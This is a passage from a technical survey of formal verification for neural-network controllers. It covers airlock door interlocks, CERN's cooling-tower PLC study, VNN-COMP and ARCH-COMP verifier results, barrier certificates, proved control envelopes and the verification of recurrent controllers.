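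### Choosing one action instead of scoring two doors

A different output layer guarantees the command property whatever the network's weights are. The network scores three actions: open A, open B, and open neither. Ordinary code then picks the action with the highest score (argmax) and issues only that command. No action opens both doors, so no input can produce two open commands, even if rounding errors change which action is picked.

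The code has to return exactly one action, even when scores are equal. If it opened every door with the maximum score, a tie between A and B would open both. A fixed order of preference avoids this, and putting "open neither" first makes ties safe as well as unambiguous.

ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, already has this form. It scores five possible pieces of advice and picks the one with the lowest score, so it can never advise a left turn and a right turn together.

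The same approach works for larger installations if the engineer can list the permitted combinations. An airlock with ten doors, only one of which may be open at a time, needs eleven actions. Two independent locks with three actions each need either nine combined actions or a separate three-way choice for each lock. The list becomes unwieldy when many parts can move at once and only a few combinations are dangerous.

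Argmax guarantees only that the network never commands both doors open at the same time. The controller may still output "open A" one step after "open B", before door B has closed. To prevent this, an engineer can require that the network never output "open A" unless B's sensor reads "closed". This requirement is also an input-output property. The set X contains the inputs on which B's sensor does not read "closed", and a violation is an input in X for which "open A" has the highest score. The output layer does not guarantee this property, so a verifier has to check the weights. Argmax also does not prevent a network from outputting "open neither" on every input.

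### A cooling tower at CERN

*Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt at CERN to verify a learned controller in PLC code. The controller is a preliminary network for the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider. It imitates an optimiser too demanding for a PLC and has four hidden layers of eight neurons. From three input temperatures, it selects one of three modes (ventilation, showering or bypass) and sets the fan speed.

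Lopez-Miguel and colleagues checked six kinds of property with three tools. PLCverif, the CERN tool from the previous section, worked directly on the PLC code and used CBMC, a model checker for C programs, for the search. Z3 is a general SMT solver, and nnenum is a neural network verifier. The times are in seconds, and the first two rows show averages over several checks.

| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Counterexample |
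|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mode can occur | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 | yes |
| Each range of fan speeds can occur | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 | yes |
| In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60–100% | 2,469 | 1,049 | not possible | yes |
| Rising temperatures do not end ventilation | 144 | 727 | under 1 | yes |
| No overflow in the mode scores | 11 | not possible | not possible | no |
| A small change in temperature keeps the mode | 3,517 | 2,820 | not possible | yes |

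Some of these counterexamples do not indicate faults. To show that a mode can occur, the engineers used the tool to find a counterexample to the claim that it never does. The counterexamples to the last property show where the network switches modes, which any controller must do somewhere if it uses more than one mode over a continuous range of temperatures. The fan-speed counterexample does show a fault, because the network selects ventilation with the fan outside its permitted range. The engineers reproduced this fault in a PLC simulator.

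That replay matters because the written properties are not entirely reliable, and a "proved" verdict for a mistyped property would have been worthless. The assertion for the fan-speed rule, as printed, lacks the "not" that the others have, so it would fail whenever the controller behaves correctly. It also uses 0 as the number for ventilation, whereas the assertion about rising temperatures appears to use 2. It is unclear which tool found the replayed counterexample, because nnenum is credited in the text but listed in the results table as unable to check the property. The fault is convincing however it was found, because it appears when the PLC program runs.

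Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also tested all the properties on every combination of inputs to one decimal place. The 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations took 288 seconds in total, less than nearly every individual check with PLCverif or Z3. If the PLC only ever receives temperatures to one decimal place within those ranges, such a test is as good as a proof for properties of a single pass. It doesn't cover temperatures in between. The time needed also grows quickly. Two decimal places would mean about 261 million tests, which would take roughly three days at the same speed. Adding one more input with 100 possible values to the original test would increase its time to eight hours.

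PLCverif used the same one-decimal grid, so it also left the values between grid points unchecked. Nnenum treats the inputs as continuous, which makes its results stronger, but it checked a translated copy of the network rather than the PLC code. It also could not handle softmax, the function that turns the mode scores into probabilities, so the engineers removed it. Removing softmax does not change which mode scores highest, because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

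### Asking about two outputs at once

Another change was more serious for an interlock. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, nnenum accepted only networks with one output, so they split the controller into one network for the mode and another for the fan speed. After the split, nnenum could no longer check the fan-speed rule, which concerns both. A query about door A and door B also concerns two outputs. Checking a separate network for each door would show that each door can open, but not whether both can open on the same input.

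The limit probably applied to the number of separate output layers, not the number of values they contain. nnenum accepted the mode network, which has three scores, and it also handles the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. It would therefore have accepted an airlock network whose last layer contains both yA and yB, even with that limit. Joining the cooling tower's mode scores and fan speed into one list at the end of the network might have avoided the split.

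Current tools need this workaround less. Most read their queries in a common format, VNN-LIB, in which an engineer writes the conditions that a counterexample must satisfy. Version 1.0 already allowed conditions on several outputs to be joined with "and" and "or", so an engineer could write "yA above zero and yB above zero" directly. Many properties still required changes to the network. In one benchmark, the permitted output depended on the input, so its designers added connections that copied the inputs to the last layer, where conditions could include them.

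*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these restrictions. A single query can cover networks with several inputs and outputs, several networks, or several uses of one network. The last of these suits the cooling-tower rule about small changes in temperature, which compares the network's outputs for two similar inputs. An engineer could also write a query about separate networks for doors A and B that receive the same readings.

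Tools have adopted the new version quickly but not completely. Every benchmark in the main part of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format. Ladner and colleagues report that tools handled most of these and fell back to the old format when a benchmark contained something unknown to them. Four further benchmarks existed only in the new format. One of them compares two ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 tasks in that benchmark, and only three other tools solved any. The format and the leading tools therefore no longer have the restriction that affected the cooling tower, but an engineer still has to check that a chosen verifier supports the query.

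### Size and speed in the yearly competition

These results come from VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and in both 2025 and 2026 the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN came first in both years. Nnenum, the fastest tool in the cooling-tower study, came sixth of seven in 2025 and eleventh of thirteen in 2026.

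In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition, or 94 per cent. "Solved" includes counterexamples as well as proofs. The results on six benchmarks show why network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU: stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| cersyve: safety of control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
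| ACAS Xu: collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| TLL: synthetic networks with a lattice structure | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| ViT: image classifiers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet16: image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The largest network is a misleading guide to interlocks because its properties concern small changes to one particular image, in some tasks to a single pixel. The region X is therefore tiny compared with the set of all images, whereas an interlock has to hold for every input that can occur. The cersyve benchmark is closer to an interlock because its properties cover the entire state space of a control system and each involves two conditions on the outputs. α,β-CROWN and two other tools solved all 12 of its tasks.

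These benchmarks also show how much branch and bound contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds similar to those of α,β-CROWN, but never splits. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. On cersyve it proved none of the six that hold, whereas α,β-CROWN proved them all. Bounds alone are often enough near a single image, but they are much less useful over a whole operating range.

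Progress on speed is easiest to see on ACAS Xu, whose networks have 300 ReLUs each. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds, and three tools completed every check within it. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 46 proofs. Better algorithms and faster hardware both contributed, but the results don't show how much each did. Verification is still getting faster. Kaulen and colleagues include a claim by the α,β-CROWN team that a new way of discarding safe regions cut total running time by more than half on one kind of stability problem.

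An airlock controller with a handful of sensor inputs and a few hundred ReLUs resembles the ACAS Xu networks, so proving that it never commands both doors open should take seconds or minutes on one machine. This estimate is inferred from similar networks, since none of the benchmarks is an airlock. The proof runs before deployment, so it doesn't have to fit within a 10-millisecond scan, but engineers must repeat it whenever they retrain the network.

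Even some moderately sized networks are still hard to verify. For one 2026 benchmark, the organisers trained image classifiers to resist small disturbances and deliberately included 18 tasks that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the benchmark's 60 tasks, more than any rival verifier.

A controller that watches the doors through a camera poses an additional problem, because nobody can write down the set of all images the camera might produce. One benchmark, for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, avoids this by putting a second network in front of the controller. The second network generates the camera image from four inputs, which are the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers for other variations in the scene. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 60 tasks in this benchmark. Such a proof covers only the images the second network can produce,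 so it may not cover an unusual reflection or a dirty lens.

### Verdicts that nobody has checked

A neural network verifier is itself a complicated program, and a bug in it can make it report success when a proof has failed. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools lost points this way on the main benchmarks. These penalties overstate the number of false proofs because they also cover missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, the tool with by far the most penalties, had a late bug in the code that writes its counterexamples.

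The competition can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they can reject the verdict "holds" only if some tool produces a valid counterexample. On the ViT benchmark, for example, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN could establish only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT received full marks, as would any program that always answered "holds".

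Some benchmarks include problems with known answers. SAT ReLU has 50 solvable puzzles and 50 unsolvable ones, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty on SoundnessBench. The runner-up in the competition, Vibecheck, received none on any benchmark, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. That result is encouraging, but it is still evidence from testing.

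Agreement between tools gives an engineer some protection against mistakes in any one of them. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each reported 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. But tools that use similar methods may make the same mistakes, and two tools may disagree because they round numbers differently. A stronger safeguard would be a proof that a small separate program can check step by step. Researchers have built verifiers that produce such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring them from every entrant as a longer-term goal.

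## Proving that the doors themselves are never both open

The small network in the previous section, with outputs yA = h1 − h2 − 0.1 and yB = h2 − h1 − 0.1, never commands both doors open in the same step. But it reads only the two requests, so its commands don't depend on where the doors are. Suppose a door opens by half its travel in each step when it is commanded open, and closes by a quarter of its travel in each step when it isn't. In the run below, someone goes through door A, and then a request arrives at door B. Positions are given at the start of each step.

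| Step | Request a | Request b | Command | A open by | B open by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | open A | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | open A | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | open B | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | open B | 75% | 50% |

No row contains two open commands, so the command property holds. But both doors are open at step 3, because the network commanded B to open while A was still open. To prove the door property, an engineer has to combine facts about the network with assumptions about the doors and sensors.

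### Three queries and a door model

Suppose the network has two more inputs, cA and cB. Each is 1 when that door's sensor reads "closed" and 0 when it does not. The outputs become

yA = h1 − h2 − 0.1 − (1 − cB)

yB = h2 − h1 − 0.1 − (1 − cA)

Neither output could exceed 0.9 before this change, so an open door now keeps the other door's output at −0.1 or below. In the run above, B would get its first open command at step 6, when A has closed.

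A trained network will not have such a tidy term, so a verifier has to establish three facts about it:

- If A's sensor does not read "closed", the network does not command B to open.
- If B's sensor does not read "closed", the network does not command A to open.
- If both sensors read "closed", the network does not command both doors to open.

All three are input-output queries, like those in the previous section. For example, to check the effect of door A being open, the verifier fixes cA at 0 and lets every other input take any allowed value.

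The rest of the proof is a model of the doors and sensors. A closed door leaves its stop, the fully closed position, only during a step in which it has an open command. A sensor reads "closed" only if its door is closed at that moment. The invariant is that at least one door is closed, and three cases cover every state that satisfies it:

| Start of the step | What the network does | Result |
|---|---|---|
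| A is open, B is closed | does not command B to open | B stays closed |
| B is open, A is closed | does not command A to open | A stays closed |
| Both are closed | commands at most one to open | the other stays closed |

If at least one door is closed at the start, at least one is therefore closed at every later moment, including between sensor readings, because the door model covers the whole of each step. The proof does not use the doors' speed, so it still holds if a door jams halfway.

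The door property was not an invariant in the first section because a state could contain two open commands that had not yet taken effect. Here, a memoryless network computes new commands from the current readings each time, so no old command can take effect later.

An argmax output layer makes the query about simultaneous commands unnecessary, so only the two queries about open doors remain. These should take seconds or minutes for a network with a few hundred ReLUs, by the same estimate as before.

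The sensor inputs should come from switches rather than from a continuous position measurement. A ReLU network is continuous, so a tiny change in an input causes only a tiny change in the outputs. If it commands B to open when A is exactly closed, it also does so when A is open by some very small amount. With a continuous position input, the query about an open door A would therefore fail for every network that ever opens B. A switch avoids this because its reading jumps between 0 and 1. Alternatively, a door can count as closed while it is within, say, 2 millimetres of its stop, if the seal still holds there.

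### A sensor that is one step late

Now suppose each sensor reports its door's position from one step earlier, a delay that an input filter can cause. The network and the doors are unchanged, and the network still passes all three queries.

| Step | Request a | Request b | A's sensor | Command | A open by | B open by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | closed | open A | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | closed | open B | 50% | 0% |
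| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | not closed | none | 25% | 50% |

At step 1, door A is half open, but its sensor still reads "closed", and the network commands B to open. By step 2, both doors are open. The proof fails because the sensor violates the assumption that it reads "closed" only when the door is closed. A sensor that is late only in reporting that a door has closed would be harmless, because the controller would just wait longer.

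One way to restore the proof is to give the network its own previous command as an extra input, which ordinary code outside the network can store. The query about an open door A then becomes stricter. The network must not command B to open if A's sensor does not read "closed" or if the previous command was to open A. The query about door B changes in the same way.

Suppose the network commands B to open at step t. A's sensor reads "closed" at that step, and the reading is one step late, so A was closed at step t − 1. A also had no open command at step t − 1, so it is still closed at step t. The late reading and the previous command together establish what an immediate reading would have shown, so the three cases apply as before. If the sensor is two steps late, the network needs the previous two commands.

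Another way is to leave the network and its queries unchanged and assume more about the doors. Suppose a closed door can leave its stop during a step only if it was commanded to open in both that step and the one before, for example because a bolt has to draw back first and springs back if the command stops. If B leaves its stop during step t, the network commanded B at both t − 1 and t, so it did not command A at either step. A's sensor must also have read "closed" at step t, so A was closed at t − 1. A has had no open command since then, so it stays closed throughout step t.

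As with the delayed airlock program in the section on PLCs, ordinary induction fails for both repaired versions, but k-induction with k = 2 succeeds. Ordinary induction fails here because of a state in which door A is open, the stored reading is "closed", and there is no recent command to open A.

### Why the general problem is harder

Fink and colleagues distinguish static properties, which concern a single pass through the network, from temporal ones, which concern the feedback between the network and the plant. They note that a temporal property can sometimes be rewritten as a static one, but that delayed consequences and instability often prevent this. The rewriting works in the three-query proof because a closed door stays closed unless it has an open command, so the engineer can ignore nearly everything else about how the doors move.

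A heavy gate that keeps moving after its motor stops does not fit this model. Its speed matters as well as its position, and some states are safe now but lead to a violation whatever the controller does. Several general methods can handle such systems:

| Method | Period covered | What the engineer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded reachability or bounded model checking | a fixed number of steps | starting states and a model of the plant |
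| k-induction | all time | a property that follows from the last k steps |
| Barrier certificate | all time | a function whose sign separates reachable states from unsafe ones |
| Refinement of a control envelope | all time | a set of permitted commands already proved safe |

### Following all possible runs for a fixed time

A reachability tool starts with a set of initial states. It computes a set that contains all the commands the network could give in those states, and then a set that contains all the states the plant could reach under those commands. The tool repeats this for each step. If none of the state sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps.

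The sets usually have to be larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow at every step. Let x be a gate's distance from where it should be, and let the controller move the gate by u = −x/2 in each step. The new distance is x + u, so the distance halves each time. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies within about 0.001 of zero after ten steps. But a tool that bounds x and u separately computes that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and therefore that x + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Its range grows by half at each step and reaches about ±58 after ten steps.

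Better tools keep track of how the command depends on the state. Four of them took part in the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition on verifying control systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, report results on 12 benchmarks, each a simulated plant under the control of feedforward networks. One of the tools, CORA, describes sets of states by polynomials, which can follow curved shapes and preserve many dependencies. It settled 21 of its 23 tasks, with 14 proofs and 7 counterexamples. Some of its results on longer tasks were:

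| Task | Period | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance after the car ahead slows | 5 s | proved | 3 s |
| Quadrotor reaches a given height | 5 s | proved | 33 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, with ordinary training | 6 s | proved | 412 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, with training for robustness | 6 s | proved | 2 s |
| Cart balances a pole | 10 s | proved for fewer starting states | 227 s |
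| Spacecraft keeps below a speed limit while docking | 40 s | unknown | 95 s |

The proof for the cart covers 40 per cent of the original range in each of four dimensions, or less than 3 per cent of the original starting states. For the spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew explosively. The number of steps alone does not explain this growth, because the spacecraft's controller acts only 40 times in 40 seconds, while the cart's acts 500 times in 10 seconds. The growth probably came partly from the spacecraft's starting states, which fill a square 36 metres wide with a range of speeds in each direction, and partly from its network, which has 512 hidden units.

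Splitting the starting states can tighten the sets, as splitting the inputs does for a single pass. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents CLIPPER, which applies branch and bound to the whole closed loop in discrete time. On a discrete-time version of the 2025 benchmarks, CLIPPER settled two of the largest tasks, which CORA left undecided. CORA was faster on some of the others. All these results cover only a limited period.

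An airlock has to stay safe for years, but a bounded result covers only k steps. The result extends to all time if every state reachable after k steps lies inside the original starting set and all the sets in between are safe, because the same argument then applies again. An airlock may not meet this condition, because a door can stay open for as long as people keep using it. Although a normal cycle ends as it began, with both doors closed, there may be no single k after which every run has returned to the starting set.

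### Joining several copies of the network

Bounded model checking and k-induction work for learned controllers much as they do for PLC programs. The verifier joins k copies of the network with k copies of the plant model, so that each copy's command affects the next copy's input. The query therefore grows with k, and for a network with 40 ReLUs it contains 480 ReLUs when k is 12.

Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, applied k-induction to a spacecraft docking with another. The state has two position coordinates and two velocities. They first tried an existing controller with two hidden layers of 256 units. Verification took a long time, and in many regions they found counterexamples for every k they tested. In one, the spacecraft started less than a metre from its target, moved steadily away, and turned around only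 after many steps.

They then designed a controller to be easier to verify. It had two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, and they trained it from starting positions within 5 metres instead of 150. They also changed the reward to use the Manhattan distance, |x| + |y|, which a network verifier can handle more easily than the straight-line distance. They checked whether, after k steps, either this distance or the sum of the absolute velocities has fallen by more than a fixed amount ε.

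This is a progress property. The sum of the absolute velocities can never be negative, so it cannot keep falling by ε forever, and the distance must eventually fall. The k-induction used for the airlock program proved a safety property instead.

Mandal and colleagues checked positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction. They divided this region into 71 parts and used the verifier Marabou to prove the property in every part. The required k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. The median time was under 2 seconds, but one part took 72 minutes. The average was 194 seconds, so the 71 successful checks took almost four hours in total. Parts near the target were the hardest to verify.

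The result shows that the spacecraft eventually starts moving towards its target as long as it stays within the checked region. It does not show that the spacecraft obeys its speed limit or reaches the target. Proving arrival would need a second property, which Mandal and colleagues left for later work. The corresponding result for an airlock would be that a waiting request eventually makes some door start to move, which is useful but would not prove that the doors are never both open.

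They also tried several forms of reachability analysis on the same docking problem, but all failed. In one, they divided the states into cells and checked which cells the spacecraft could move between. Even after they divided the cells further, they kept finding cycles in which the spacecraft might circulate forever. A method based on certificates did prove both safety and arrival.

### Barrier certificates

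A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions. B is zero or negative in every starting state, B is positive in every unsafe state, and the system can never move from a state where B is zero or negative to one where B is positive. If such a function exists, the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

The door proof has this form. Let pA and pB be the distances of the two doors from their stops, and let B be the smaller of the two:

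B = min(pA, pB)

B is zero if at least one door is closed and positive if both are open. With immediate sensors, the three network queries and the door model imply that B can never go from zero to a positive value. For a plant with more complicated movement, finding B is the hard part.

*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) trains the controller together with a second network that serves as B. In one example, a car moving at constant speed has to follow a straight line. It starts within 1 unit of the line and must stay within 5. The controller has 5 hidden units and the barrier network has 10. Training penalises both networks wherever a condition fails at a sampled state, and the samples include a grid of 65,536 points. A total penalty of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states, so an SMT solver then checks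 them over the continuous ranges.

Their certificates are for controllers that act continuously, so the last condition requires B to be decreasing wherever it is zero. A controller that acts in steps can jump across the boundary where B is zero, so it needs a condition that compares B before and after each step.

A certificate can also prove progress. In the one that worked for docking, a function V is at most β in every starting state and at least α in every unsafe state, where α is greater than β. As long as V is at most β and the spacecraft has not arrived, V falls by at least ε in each step. V therefore never reaches α, and the spacecraft never becomes unsafe. V is also never below γ, so the spacecraft must arrive within (β − γ)/ε steps. Such a function for an airlock would show that the doors are never both open and that a person waiting at a door eventually gets through.

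For the docking problem, the controller and the certificate were both networks, and Marabou checked the conditions. Fink and colleagues wrote in 2025 that constructing valid certificates for large nonlinear networks was still an active research problem. A learned certificate also makes the final check harder, because the verifier has to analyse it as well as the controller.

### Comparing the network with a proved envelope

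Control engineers have worked out safe rules for many machines. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that reuses such results. It starts from a control envelope, which specifies the commands a controller may give in each state. Once someone has proved that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe for all time, the verifier only has to show that the network stays within it.

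The interactive theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof about the envelope, which uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with continuously moving objects. The proof supplies an invariant that describes the states in which the safety guarantee applies. A procedure called ModelPlex uses the envelope to derive a formula that determines whether a command is permitted in a given state. VerSAILLE combines the invariant and this formula into a single query: does the network give a forbidden command in any state that satisfies the invariant? If a sound verifier proves that it does not, the closed loop is safe for all time.

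Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a deliberately simple example. A car has position p, which must stay above zero, and its controller directly sets the velocity v at least once every T seconds. The envelope permits any velocity for which p + Tv > 0, so the car cannot reach zero before the controller acts again. The invariant is p > 0, and the query for the network is

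if p > 0, then p + Tv > 0

If T is half a second, a network that computes v = −p passes because p − p/2 is positive, while one that computes v = −3p fails because p − 3p/2 is negative. The query contains no differential equation or repeated steps because the proof about the envelope already covers both.

The airlock's envelope permits an open command for one door only if the other door is closed and has no open command. The invariant is that at least one door is closed. Checking a network against the envelope produces the three queries from the start of this section. After retraining the network, an engineer would have to repeat the queries but not the proof about the doors.

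The disadvantage is that the network must obey the envelope in every state the invariant covers, including states it would never reach in practice. An envelope may also forbid safe commands. A counterexample to the query therefore does not always lead to an accident.

Realistic envelopes also cause a technical problem, because a car's stopping distance depends on the square of its speed and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which encloses each curved condition between linear ones and passes the simplified queries to an ordinary network verifier. Some of the counterexamples it returns may be false. A ReLU network is linear within the region around each counterexample, so Mosaic can replace the network there with a simple formula and use an SMT solver to check the original condition exactly. This makes the method complete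 for polynomial conditions on ReLU networks.

Teuber and colleagues' main test was a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advice determines which one is used. The researchers checked eight of the networks for cases where the other aircraft flies level, with height differences of up to 8,000 feet. They took the envelope and its safety proof from earlier research on collision avoidance.

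Two networks passed, after 17 and 21 minutes. The other six failed. Listing all their counterexample regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network, but the first counterexample appeared within 84 minutes for each. In one case, the pilot had been told to climb, and the network then advised a descent that led to a near collision six seconds later. The two proofs do not make the whole system safe, because one of the unsafe networks may give the next advice. The proofs also exclude the output "clear of conflict". Both networks that passed had counterexamples when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

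CORA settled each of the eight versions of a related ARCH-COMP benchmark in less than a quarter of a second, with three proofs and five counterexamples. But those checks used smaller networks, assumed a fixed rule for how the pilot reacts, and covered only ten seconds of flight from a band of starting heights 4 feet wide. VerSAILLE took hours because it covered the whole range of heights with no limit on time.

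### Two networks on a simulated highway

Prebet and colleagues applied the same method to a car following another in a single lane. The network chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. They wanted to prove that the cars never collide, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can and the network's next decision comes up to T seconds later.

The absence of a collision is not an invariant, because a car may be too close and too fast to stop in time. The invariant instead compares where the two cars would come to rest. Let x be the position of the following car, v its speed and b the braking it can always achieve. Let X, V and B be the position, speed and strongest possible braking of the car ahead, and let L be the length of a car. The main condition is

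x + v²/(2b) + L < X + V²/(2B)

If the car accelerates or keeps its speed, the envelope also accounts for the distance it covers before the next decision. Prebet and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that this envelope prevents collisions for all time and for any values of the constants within their stated limits. Checking all their proofs took about three minutes, but people first had to write the models and guide the proofs.

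Both tested networks failed. For the first, the verifier found 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. Braking could have prevented all 538. Emergency stops were rare in training, so the network had not learned to leave enough room for them.

The second network was smaller, with two layers of 16 units, and its training included frequent emergency stops. It never crashed in 1,000 simulated runs with a braking car ahead. The verifier still found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours, and simulations started in these regions produced thousands of crashes.

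A few crashes occurred even when the following car braked immediately, which the proof had ruled out. Prebet and colleagues traced these to the simulator moving the cars in steps that were too coarse. With finer steps, immediate braking prevented most of these crashes, but the network's own choices still led to a crash in almost every case.

Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator's original "brake" command did not always slow the car. The command lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would therefore accelerate to 15 when told to brake. The researchers had to train new networks with commands that matched their model.

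The door model contains a similar assumption about what commands do. A door's motor might start one step after an open command, even if the controller has withdrawn the command by then. In that case, the controller can command B to open, get a reading that B is still closed, and command A to open in the next step. B starts to open during that step, and A starts to open one step later, before B has had time to close. Both doors are then open, although the network passes all three queries and the sensors are correct.

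## Controllers with internal memory or no fixed number of steps

The network in the door proof kept nothing between steps. When a late sensor meant the previous command had to be remembered, ordinary code stored it, and the engineer knew exactly what the stored value meant. A recurrent neural network has its own memory, called the hidden state, which is a list of numbers that it computes at each step and reads back at the next. Training determines what those numbers record. Fink and colleagues left recurrent networks out of their review for CERN, noting that they are significantly harder to verify.

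### A controller that remembers who has been waiting

One hidden number is enough to show the difficulty. As before, a and b are the requests at doors A and B, each between 0 and 1, and a positive output is a command to open. The hidden state h starts at 0, and at each step the network computes

yA = 2a − 1

yB = b − 2a + 0.5h − 1.1

h' = max(0, 0.5h + b)

Here h' is the value of h at the next step. Because h grows while someone waits at door B, a persistent request counts for more than a new one. With a = 0 and b = 1, door B stays shut in the first step and opens in the second, when h has reached 1.

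If both outputs are positive, a is above 0.5. Since b is at most 1, yB can then be positive only if h is above 2.2. The command property therefore depends on how large h can become. A verifier that treats h as an input with no upper limit finds a counterexample at a = 0.6, b = 1 and h = 3, where both outputs are 0.2, but it does not determine whether h can reach 3.

The bound 0 ≤ h ≤ 2 is an invariant. If h is between 0 and 2, then so are 0.5h + b and h'. Since h starts at 0, it stays in that range however long the controller runs. A single-pass query with h limited to [0, 2] then proves the command property.

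Without this invariant, the k-induction from the earlier sections does not work, because for any k the step case can start from an h so large that it is still too high after k halvings.

### Unrolling the network

Unrolling avoids the search for an invariant but covers only a fixed number of steps. The verifier makes one copy of the network for each step and passes the hidden state from each copy to the next, which produces an ordinary feedforward network. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues proved in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019) that the unrolled network gives the same outputs as the original for every input sequence of the chosen length. A complete verification method for feedforward networks is therefore also complete for runs of the recurrent network of that length.

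They tested the method on a network with 16 hidden units that had to keep a pendulum upright by pushing it one way or the other. In one counterexample, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the network pushes it in the same direction three times, and it ends up more than 2.5 degrees off vertical. They checked runs of up to eight steps. At each step, their tool unrolled the whole history again, so the better of their two encodings grew from 273 variables for one step to 4,970 for eight.

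Hosseini and Lomuscio, in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, replaced the repeated unrolling with a more direct encoding for a mixed-integer solver. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, then added bound propagation, which shows that many ReLUs can only be in one case. They compared the methods on a simulated lunar lander whose controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units:

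| Steps | 2019 unrolling | Direct encoding | With bounds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 7 minutes | under 30 s | under 15 s |
| 5 | over 2 hours | about 80 s | about 50 s |
| 10 | out of time | 23 to 37 minutes | 7 to 9 minutes |

Even the fastest method covers very little of an airlock's operating time. At 100 milliseconds per step, which is slow for a PLC, ten steps last one second.

### Finding an invariant automatically

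Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, keep the query the same size regardless of the length of the run. They turn each stored value into an ordinary input and add the step number t as another. A proposed invariant bounds the stored values in terms of t. An ordinary network verifier must then show that one step preserves these bounds and that no stored values within them can violate the property. On one small network, their tool answered a query about 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

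The tool looks for limits that are proportional to the number of completed steps. In the waiting example, the tightest upper limit of this form is h ≤ t − 1. This limit proves the command property for the first three steps, but at step 4 it allows h = 3, which causes a false alarm.

Jacoby and colleagues found that their limits became looser over time in the same way. Their main test had 2,850 queries about speaker-identification networks. Each query covered a run of 2 to 20 steps and disturbances of at most 0.01 to one fixed input. The tool proved 1,919 queries and left 931 undecided, and it generally proved fewer for longer runs. Each query has a maximum number of steps, so these proofs do not cover runs of unlimited length.

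Constant limits hold at every time step, and they are easy to find when the feedback is weak. Suppose the positive feedback weights into each ReLU unit add up to at most r, where r is below 1, and everything else contributes at most m. If all units start in the range from 0 to m/(1 − r), they stay there, so the range is an invariant. In the waiting example, r is 0.5 and m is 1, which gives the limit of 2. Ordinary training does not guarantee that r is below 1. A unit that keeps a running count of all door cycles has a feedback weight of exactly 1, so no constant limit holds for it.

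Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants without choosing their form in advance. They can start from the initial states and repeatedly add the states the system can reach in one more step, until there are no new ones. In the waiting example this process never ends, because the upper limit on h rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and so on without reaching 2.

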